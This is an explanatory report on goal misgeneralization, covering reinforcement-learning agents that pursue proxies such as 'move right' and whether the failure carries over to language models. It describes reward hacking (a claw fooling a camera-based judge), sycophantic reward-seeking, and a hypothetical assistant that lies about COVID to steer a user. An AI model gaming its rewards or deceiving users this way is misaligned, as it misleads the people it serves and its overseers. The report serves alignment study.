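# Do goal failures seen in reinforcement-learning agents carry over to language models trained on next-token prediction?

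## What is being compared?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to play a video game whose only reward came from a coin at the far right of every level. When they moved the coin, the networks still cleared the obstacles and ran to the far right, often skipping the coin. It is not obvious whether language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn wrong goals in the same way, because they spend most of their training predicting text without a reward.

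The researchers who first described the failure differ on how broadly it applies. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) hold in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that it can occur in any learning system, including language models. Langosco and colleagues were more cautious. They saw a resemblance to image classifiers and other supervised models that rely on unreliable features, but they thought it was hard to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill in those models, whereas they could separate the two in game-playing agents.

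### Two ways to train a network

In the coin game, the network is a policy, which is a rule that takes the picture on the screen as input and outputs an action, such as a step or a jump. The game returns a number after each action, 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) so that actions that led to a higher total become more probable. The adjusted policy plays a little differently and reaches different screens, and the cycle repeats. Nobody shows the network a correct move, and its only feedback is the number it receives for actions it actually took.

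This is reinforcement learning. Reward training of a language model follows the same cycle, with text in place of moves. The model writes a response, a scorer grades it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Both can use the same algorithm. The coin agents learned by proximal policy optimization, which keeps each update small, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes it as the common choice for training language models on human preferences.

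Next-token prediction starts from text that already exists. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the earlier tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and training raises the probability of the one that actually does. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, which *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) defines as an average over the text:

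L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it, and the sum runs over all positions. Take the sentence "She picked up the coin", count each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Token that comes next | Probability the model gave it | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.02 | 3.91 |
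| picked | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| up | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| coin | 0.005 | 5.30 |

The last column adds up to about 15, and dividing by five gives a loss of 2.99. A model that gave every token a probability of about 1 in 20 would have the same loss. "Up" adds almost nothing to the loss, because little else follows "She picked". If an update raises the probability of "coin" to 0.05, its entry falls to 3.00 and the loss falls to 2.53.

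No model reaches zero loss on real text, because the same words can be followed by different continuations. In the example, she might equally have picked up the phone. The best a model can do is match how often each continuation occurs in the training text. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes this kind of training as fitting the distribution of the data, and notes that the model learns the data's imbalances along with its facts.

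During next-token training, the model's predictions also don't change the text. If the model predicts "phone" where the text has "coin", its next prediction is still based on the text with "coin", whereas a reinforcement-learning agent that jumps into a pit has to continue from the pit. The text also provides a correct answer at every position, while the coin game gives a reward once per level.

This report compares two ways of changing a network's weights, next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. The same network can go through both, so a predictor and a policy need not be different sorts of machine. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate label for the mechanism but an incomplete one for the systems people build around it. If developers connect a language model to a search engine, let some of its tokens trigger searches,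 and feed the results back in as text, its predictions work as a policy over actions.

### How developers build an assistant

Current assistants are trained with both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a long first stage called pretraining, followed by several shorter stages grouped as post-training.

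Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large and varied body of text, and the result is called a base model. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. Given "Write a poem about rain", it may well continue with another writing exercise, as if the prompt came from a worksheet.

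The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example responses of the kind they want and continue next-token training on them. The loss stays the same, but the text is now a much smaller, deliberately chosen set.

The language model then goes through reward training, where scores can come from another model or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics or programming, a program can score the responses instead. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training, lists unit tests and exact-match checks among the usual scorers.

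Few developers publish their full training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The amounts below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and describe the "Think" variant, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Material | What training rewards or raises |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code | Probability of the next token |
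| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, weighted to mathematics, code and question answering | Probability of the next token |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | Probability of the next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.3 million example responses | Probability of the next token |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of responses, one better and one worse | The better response over the worse |
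| Reward training | About 100,000 prompts | Score from a checking program or a judging model |

Preference tuning does not fit neatly into either kind of training. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a reward model. Ettinger and colleagues took the better response in each pair from a large outside model and the worse one from a small outside model, so Olmo 3 learned from a comparison between two other systems. This stage is not reward training as defined above, because the scored outputs are not the model's own.

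The division of computing time supports the premise that language models learn mostly by prediction. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report that the final 32-billion-weight model took 1,120,912 hours of processor time for everything up to and including fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and 96,561 hours for preference tuning and reward training together. About 92 percent of the time therefore went into next-token prediction. Of the energy used in the later stages, 87 percent went to generating the model's own responses, as one would expect from a method that makes its own training material. The 92 percent share depends on how long reward training runs. Ettinger and colleagues later extended the reward run from 750 steps to 2,300, and stopped because they lacked computing power, while performance was still improving. The largest commercial models may well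 have a different split, but their developers seldom publish it.

The training stages also overlap. The midtraining text for Olmo 3 deliberately includes instructions with responses and written-out reasoning, so even its base model has been trained on a good deal of assistant-like behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* proposes reward training on ordinary pretraining text, in which the model reasons about what the next passage will be and its prediction is checked against the real one. The labels "base model" and "reward-trained model" are still useful, but experimenters have to check how each model was trained and on what data.

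### The vocabulary of failure

The intended goal is what the designers want the system to achieve, and what a correct reward or label measures. In the game, that is getting the coin. A proxy is a feature or goal that matches the intended one throughout training but can differ from it later. "Get to the far right" is a proxy for "get the coin", and as long as every coin lies at the far right, pursuing either goal earns the same reward.

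Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain in general terms that two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which setting training produces depends on the kinds of solution the network and its training method favour, and partly on luck, such as the weights' random starting values.

The new data matter because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it later meets. Moving the coin is a distribution shift. A level with the coin halfway along is also a separating example, a case in which the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. A shift can occur without any separating examples. For instance, new wallpaper in the game would change the data, but getting the coin and going to the far right would still require the same behaviour.

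A network can fail in two ways when conditions differ from training. In a capability failure, it stops doing anything competent, such as when a game agent dies or gets stuck against a wall. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues a proxy for the intended goal, even though its training feedback was correct. For example, the agent may run the level skilfully but arrive at the wrong place. Shah and colleagues don't require the system to have an inner wish, only behaviour that fits one goal and not the other.

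A language model could be fine-tuned on examples in which every request that should be refused also contains a swear word. It is meant to learn to refuse harmful requests, but it could learn the proxy of refusing requests that contain swearing. The two rules give different results on a harmless question that contains a swear word, such as one about a blocked drain. A model that fluently and politely declines to answer has misgeneralized, while a reply of gibberish would only mean that the model is broken.

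The condition that feedback be correct excludes reward hacking, a better-known problem in which the reward is flawed and the system scores well without doing what anyone wanted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it through a camera, and it learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping. Automatic checks can also be wrong. Verma reports a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Since human preferences and automatic checks are both imperfect, a badly behaved assistant could be an example of reward hacking or of a goal failure despite correct feedback, and one has to inspect the feedback to find out which.

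Reward-seeking is narrower than reward hacking because it requires a model to act on what it believes its grader rewards. For instance, a reward-seeking model might agree with a reader's politics because it expects agreement to score well. Reward hacking can happen without such a belief. The claw learned to move to a certain position because that position had scored highly before, and this required no concept of a judge.

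### Three versions of the question

"Do language models misgeneralize goals?" combines three questions, one for each kind of model: base models, which have only been trained to predict text; models fine-tuned on examples; and pretrained models later trained with rewards. Researchers tend to study these settings separately. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, lists goal misgeneralization in agents alongside the finding that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow topic can make it misbehave broadly. Both are unintended generalization, but they are not necessarily the same failure.

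Good behaviour in a base model would be little evidence that its fine-tuned descendants behave well, because a few thousand hand-picked examples can contain a coincidence, like the swear words above, that trillions of tokens of miscellaneous text do not. For the same reason, if a model learned a proxy in fine-tuning, that would be little evidence that the base model had learned it too.

Results from fine-tuning also don't carry over to reward training. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* cites several studies suggesting that supervised fine-tuning often encourages surface memorization, while reinforcement learning produces deeper generalization. If they are right, reward training might weaken a proxy that a model had learned from examples. But the coin agents learned their proxy through reinforcement learning, so the method is evidently not enough by itself to fix the problem.

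A proxy found in a finished, reward-trained assistant could also have come from any of the earlier training stages. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how reasoning models and conversational models choose between risky options, using versions of Olmo 3 saved after successive stages. It found no systematic change from preference tuning or reward training, and the most likely source of the difference between the two kinds of model was supervised fine-tuning. Reward training would have been an easy wrong guess, because Morrison and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight reasoning variant processed about 33 times as many tokens in that stage as its conversational counterpart. The paper studied attitudes to risk, not proxies, but the source of a proxy could be misjudged in the same way.

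Pretraining can mislead in a similar way. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when a model has already seen the test questions, meaningless rewards can improve its score as much as true ones. The improvement then seems to come from the reward, though the model already had the knowledge. Partly for this reason, they also released versions of Olmo 3 that go straight from the base model to reward training, without supervised fine-tuning and with the test material filtered out. Those versions are closer to the coin agents than an ordinary assistant is, but they differ greatly from the coin agents in starting from a network already trained on several trillion tokens.

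## What went wrong in the reinforcement-learning agents?

Langosco and colleagues trained the coin agents from scratch on 100,000 automatically generated levels of the game CoinRun. The coin lay next to the end wall, and touching it ended the level. A training run took 200 million time steps, or about 30 hours on a graphics processor. The levels varied so much that memorizing a sequence of moves would not have worked, so the agents had to learn to play.

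Agents trained from different random seeds failed in the same way when the researchers moved the coin. People had discussed this danger informally since at least 2016, but these experiments were the first to demonstrate it.

### Did the agents really ignore the coin?

Counting collected coins doesn't show whether an agent has learned to seek them, because an agent that runs to the right will hit some by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude program that only cycled through three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and pits, so its score doesn't show that it had even partly learned to seek the coin. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall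 while the coin lay in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary remedy, but this comparison does not depend on it.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment using a different learning algorithm and a network with a memory, which the original agents lacked. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible as when it could see the coin. In a similar comparison, however, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on them. In all three checks, the right-hand end mattered far more than the coin.

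### Places, colours and keys

In CoinRun, the agent learned to move in a particular direction as a proxy for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in other games, where the proxies were a place, a colour and a useful object.

One agent, drawn as a mouse, searched mazes for a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved it, the mouse found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

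In another maze task, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there). The target in training was always both yellow and a line, and Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

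The third game contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless and this delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed as icons in a corner of the screen.

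This case differs from the coin and cheese cases because collecting keys was never a perfect proxy for opening chests. An agent needs keys to open chests, and the trained agent did open them, but it put too much weight on collecting keys. This hurt its performance only when keys were plentiful.

### Two proxies in one agent

The coin agents had two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chose the moves, and the critic estimated how much reward was still to come from the current screen. Training used that estimate to judge whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. Both parts read the screen through the same image-processing layers, so one might expect them to learn the same goal.

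Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned that being at the end wall was valuable.

To test whether the actor had learned the same goal as the critic, they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An actor heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right every time it reached it (n = 114), even though the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's proxy was "move right", and the critic's was "be at the wall".

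Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to the two parts' inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution each tends to learn when several fit the data. Both solutions also worked on the training levels, so training did not correct either one. The critic could predict reward from the sight of the end wall, since a coin was close by. The actor could move right until the level ended at the coin, and it never had to learn to stop because no training level continued past the wall.

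This result complicates the idea that agents learn proxy goals because their value estimates are wrong. Even a critic that had learned the coin's true value could have been paired with an actor that ran to the right. The result also shows that "the agent's goal" can be an imprecise phrase, since the critic in one trained network assigned high value to one destination while the actor headed for another.

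### Monsters, trees and a misleading partner

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed the game between training and testing. Shah and colleagues showed that letting an agent play for longer can cause a goal failure even without such a change.

Shah and colleagues' monster game takes place on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple is worth +1 and a collision with a monster is worth -1, unless the agent has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples. They trained some agents on games of 25 steps and others on games of 100 or 200, then tested all of them on games of 200.

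Monsters are almost always present for the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on short games learned to favour shields. In the longer test games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields when they could have been collecting apples. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour fell between the intended goal and the most extreme version of the proxy. Agents trained on 100-step games had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

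The short games contained evidence about which objects earned a reward, since the agents sometimes received one for eating apples and never received one for a shield. But favouring shields worked well enough over 25 steps that training put little pressure on the agents to drop the habit.

In a related game, an agent received a reward for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it usually chopped down every tree and then received almost no reward for a long time. Because a few trees grew back and the agent was still training, it eventually learned to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent chopped down all the trees and could not recover.

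They also found an unintended example in an agent from another research project. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied it. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route after the partner disappeared.

Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert, collected repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and it lowered the score much less.

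The agent also received its past rewards as input, so it had information showing that something was wrong. But following the partner had never led to a run of penalties during training, and the agent had not learned to stop following when one occurred. The agent was also trained to predict the partner's position, which may have made the partner more prominent to the network, but it was never rewarded for following the partner.

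Researchers deliberately constructed most of these examples. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples therefore give little information about how likely the failure is in practice. The experiments show that the failure can happen when the rewards are correct, and they give some idea of when it happens.

### Why a proxy can win

Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for a goal failure. Training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it will fail at everything when the environment changes. There must also be a proxy for the intended goal.

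These conditions are easy to meet, because training for any difficult task has to be varied and complicated environments contain many proxies. Variety also doesn't help if it leaves the goal and its proxy linked. CoinRun's levels differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, which taught the agents to play well, but the coin was in the same place in every level.

The conditions also aren't sufficient, because an agent that meets both could still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead when the proxy is easier to learn. The proxy may depend on simpler features, or on features that the network picks up more readily, as was apparently the case for "move right" compared with "find the coin". It may also be denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often. In the chest game, an agent comes across keys before it can open any chests, so collecting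 keys marks its progress more often than opening chests does.

The paper compares agents that learn a proxy for the true reward to humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who care more about food and love. It also cites earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. A proxy can therefore be useful to learn in training, and an agent that learns one has not necessarily been trained badly by the usual measures.

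This account is limited because it mostly explains results after the fact. Nobody had an independent measure of how easy "move right" was to learn before the agents learned it, and Langosco and colleagues leave open which proxies an agent is most likely to learn.

### How many separating examples are enough?

If a coincidence in the training levels causes the problem, breaking the coincidence should fix it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of CoinRun training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and higher percentages helped further. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agents then found coins anywhere, including in the left-hand part, where they had never seen one.

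The failure was harder to remove in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer marked the cheese's exact location.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why a few separating examples may not be enough. Their setting has a true goal, a proxy and many levels. In some levels, every strategy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so training on them can never discourage the proxy. In the separating levels, some strategy that is best for the proxy earns a true reward more than C below the best possible, where total rewards run from 0 to 1. Separating levels make up a share α of training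 and a larger share β of deployment, when the agent is in use.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize average reward over the training levels. In practice it stops a little short of the maximum, by some amount up to ε. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best average reward in training,
- pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and
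- falls more than β × C short of the best true reward there.

Suppose 1 percent of training levels are separating and training gets within 0.02 of the best possible average reward. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, even if it earns nothing in the separating levels, so its training score is no reason to reject it. If 95 percent of deployment levels are separating and C is 0.8, its average reward there is more than 0.76 below the best possible.

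The theorem proves that such a policy exists and looks like a good one. Whether training will find it depends on the inductive biases, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The proposed remedy replaces average reward with regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent's policy earns:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, V is the expected total reward under the true goal, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In minimax expected regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's expected regret is highest, and the agent is trained to make that worst-case regret small. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can produce high regret by picking mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, and the mouse then trains on those mazes.

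According to the second theorem, a policy within ε of the best by this standard is also within ε of the best true reward in deployment, however common separating levels are there. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy plays every level optimally and has zero regret. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on the adversary's worst choice of levels, and therefore on any other mix, including the one in deployment.

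This guarantee assumes that the adversary can produce the kinds of level the agent will meet in deployment, and that the reward is correct in those levels. It doesn't cover situations that the designers haven't thought of, or in which they can't say what the right behaviour would be.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three grid games. In one, cheese usually lay in a corner; in another, it usually lay on a dish; the third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents on no separating levels and on only separating levels. Ordinary training, which drew levels at random from this mix, produced agents that pursued the proxy unless separating levels made up at least about 10 percent of training in the corner and chest games, and about 1 percent in the dish game. The 2 percent that was enough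 in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The regret-based methods kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained on those more often. In the corner game, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when 1 percent of the underlying levels were separating. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also edited stored levels to make similar ones. When the researchers calculated each level's best possible score exactly, ACCEL was very robust in all three games, even with 1 separating level in 100,000.

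Calculating exactly how much better an agent could have done in a level is only practical in small games. The alternative was to estimate this from the highest score the agent had ever achieved in that level, and in the chest game this made ACCEL do worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely reaches a high score by luck, so the method underestimates how much better the agent could have done and skips the levels it needs. So finding separating examples can require a good idea of what success in them would look like.

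### Goals left over from earlier training

The agents described so far each trained on one task, but language models train in several stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to goals when agents also train in stages. They trained 298 agents to reach objects in small mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single target, while others trained on one target and then another. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

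Brown and Young then gave every agent a choice between two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 different objects and 100 trials for each pair. The agents chose mostly consistently, even though training had not prepared them for these choices. The researchers used three quarters of each agent's choices to give every object a score, like a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, those scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs.

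That figure measures how consistent an agent's choices are with one another. Brown and Young built a separate model to predict those choices from the agent's training history, using 57 adjustable numbers shared across all the agents. It predicted the right object in 87.71 percent of pairs. That result came from fitting the model to all the data, but its average error hardly rose when they withheld a quarter of the training histories and tested it on those.

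After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of their first target, even features that the second target lacked. A version of the model that used only the last stage correctly predicted 77.28 percent of the agents' choices. A version that used both stages but treated them as simultaneous predicted 87.10 percent, and adding the order of the stages improved accuracy much less than adding the first stage did.

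The model gives a simple account of how old goals persist. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training on a target raises the values of its features until the target is worth enough for the agent to pursue it reliably. Suppose that "enough" is 2, all features start at 0, and all are equally easy to learn. An agent trains on a red cross and then on a black cross:

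| Feature | Value after the red cross | Value after the black cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 1.5 |
| Black | 0 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the black cross is already worth 1 because of its shape. Training only has to add the other 1, which is split between "cross" and "black". The value of "red" doesn't fall, because no red object appears in that stage. Given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, the agent then tends to choose the red one, even though its most recent target was black. If the black cross had been its only target, "black" would have reached 1.

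Brown and Young observed these effects in the real agents, too. A feature shared by both targets became stronger, and the new feature that came with it gained less value than it otherwise would have. When two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young also found that shape generally guided the agents more than colour did, whereas in Langosco and colleagues' maze, colour mattered more than shape. The two studies used different networks and objects, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither preference should be treated as a general fact about reinforcement learning. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, with one learning algorithm, one network design and at most two stages. It is unknown whether their model would work for longer training or for networks that process text.

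### What a language-model case would have to share

Shah and colleagues include a prompted language model, Gopher, among their examples, and researchers have since applied the term to many kinds of unwanted behaviour. A case that really resembles the agents' failure would have these features:

- The reward or labels were correct, which excludes reward hacking.
- One can name the proxy in advance and show that it matched the intended goal in all or nearly all of the training data.
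- The model could do the intended thing in the test cases. A model that cannot tell whether a request is harmful has a different problem from one that can tell but refuses because of a swear word.
- The proxy predicts what the model does across many new separating examples, and does so better than chance, accident or a general habit would. The invisible coin played this part in CoinRun, and a model that refuses half of all requests needs a similar comparison.
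- Adding enough separating examples to the training data weakens the proxy. The amount can vary a great deal, as the games showed, so a small addition that fails would not rule it out.
- The training history is known well enough to say which stage produced the proxy, since a goal can outlast the stage that taught it.

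## Can a model that predicts text have a goal?

An experimenter can check most of those features from the training data and the model's behaviour. The word "goal" is harder to carry over from a game agent to a base model. Whether a base model can have a goal depends on the definition, and the two groups that first studied the failure define the word differently.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues start from a trajectory, which is the sequence of situations a system met and the actions it took. They compare two explanations of it. In the first, the system is an agent that pursues some reward. In the second, it is a device that follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. Nobody knows beforehand which reward or which rule to try, so each explanation averages over many candidates:

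p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here τ is the trajectory, R is a possible reward, d is a possible device, and η is the prior, the weight a candidate has before anyone looks at the trajectory. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the true reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The reward that best explains the trajectories is then the goal the policy appears to pursue.

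They tried this definition out on a 20-by-20 grid. Each candidate reward paid 1 for reaching one particular square, and all accessible squares had equal weight. An agent headed for its square but made some share of its moves at random. A device saw only what kind of cell lay ahead of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and chose its move from that. The researchers then compared the explanations on four kinds of path:

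| Path | −log p, agent | −log p, device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it happens on a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. In the second row the gap is 15.9, so with natural logarithms the agent explanation gives that path about 8 million times the probability that the device explanation does. The third row imitates a capability failure, which the device explanation fits slightly better. The misdirected path and the fully successful one both score 0.9999 because the comparison only detects whether behaviour has a direction, and we need the low reward to tell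 that the direction is wrong.

The researchers generated these paths by script, and modelled the second row on the mouse that ran to the corner without the cheese. The table therefore shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but it doesn't measure a trained network. The result also depends on which devices the researchers allowed. Their devices had no access to their own position, so none could head for a particular square. A device with a separate instruction for every square could reproduce any route, but there would be so many such devices that each would have a tiny prior weight.

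Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments, and text is a very large environment. The candidate rewards would have to include everything a writer might be trying to achieve, and the candidate devices every habit of grammar, format and genre that could produce the same words. Many texts also contain several people with different aims, and the researchers note that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into their framework.

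### Behaviour that fits a goal

Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with training it from scratch. Tuning includes rewording the prompt and fine-tuning on a small amount of data. They call the model's behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

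Shah and colleagues' definition is stricter than Langosco and colleagues' in one respect. Suppose a coin agent runs to the end wall because it cannot recognize a coin anywhere else, and teaching it to do so would take as long as training a new agent. It acts like an agent and earns little reward, so it meets Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

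In other respects their definition is much broader, since it covers anything that learns. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and they are willing to describe its goal as detecting rulers. They also invent a flight-booking program that consists of three weights, for price, stops and night travel. The program looks for weights that explain the past choices of Alice, a customer who hates stops, dislikes night flights and prefers to pay less. Both times, she took the only non-stop flight, although it left at night and was not the cheapest. A strong dislike of stops explains both choices whatever the other two weights are. The program happens to settle on weights that favour expensive night flights, and on Alice's next trip it books the worst flight available.

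Shah and colleagues drew on the intentional stance, the practice of explaining a system as if it had aims whenever doing so predicts its behaviour. A goal in their sense need not be represented anywhere inside the model, so even three numbers can have one, though saying so may seem excessive. They do require the unintended goal to be a non-trivial task that the model performs almost perfectly.

Knowing that a system has a goal in this thin sense isn't enough to predict what it will do when something gets in its way. In another of their hypothetical cases, an assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life before the pandemic, when she always meets friends in restaurants. A system with a mere habit would suggest a restaurant during the pandemic and switch to a video call when she asked for one. The assistant instead tries to persuade her to go to the restaurant, and falsely tells her that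 vaccinated people cannot catch COVID. Both systems have misgeneralized under the definition, but only the second looks for new ways to get her into a restaurant. People who worry about an AI system's goals usually have this second kind of behaviour in mind.

### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues applied their definition to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Their prompt described a computer system that asks for the values of any unknown variables and gives the result once it has them all. Ten example dialogues followed. In each, a person asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as q + f, and the computer asked for one variable, then the other, then gave its answer.

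The test expressions had between zero and three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, the researchers generated 100 prompts and measured the probability Gopher assigned to a question or an answer as the next line. Gopher handled expressions with one unknown and with three. But for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it produced the question "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user replied "6".

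The intended goal was to work out the expression without bothering the user more than necessary. Gopher's behaviour was consistent with a different goal, to ask at least one question before answering. Both goals fit all ten examples. Gopher was capable of the intended behaviour, since it could add 6 and 2, and the prompt's opening description mentioned expressions with no unknowns. The researchers had suspected in advance that a system which needs to gather information for a task might come to gather it for its own sake, and the first task they designed around that idea produced the effect.

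However, Gopher's weights did not change in this experiment. Its "training" was a prompt of ten dialogues that contained the coincidence. The result shows that a text predictor can pick up a proxy from its prompt, but not that pretraining gave Gopher a lasting goal of asking questions. A different prompt would presumably have removed the habit.

A sceptic can also say that Gopher was just completing a pattern. Pretraining taught it to estimate what comes next, and all ten dialogues in its prompt had continued with a question. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a run of identical results, gives an 11/12 chance that an eleventh dialogue would do the same. On this reading, Gopher made a sensible prediction from a misleading prompt that the researchers had given it.

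Gopher adjusted its questions to one unknown and to three, whereas a model that copied the shape of the examples would have asked two every time. It had apparently picked up most of the intended rule. A sceptic can still propose a pattern that fits every result, such as "begin with a question, then ask about whatever is still unknown". The goal of asking at least once fits them too, and the two descriptions make the same predictions about these dialogues. Langosco and colleagues' definition would not decide between them either. An agent that likes to ask and a device that opens with a question both make "What's 6?" probable, so the conclusion would depend on the prior probability assigned to each.

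To tell whether Gopher has a goal of asking questions or is only following a pattern, one would have to put an obstacle in its way. For example, the user could say at the start that they will not answer any questions. If Gopher then found another way to ask one, a goal would explain behavior that a pattern would not.

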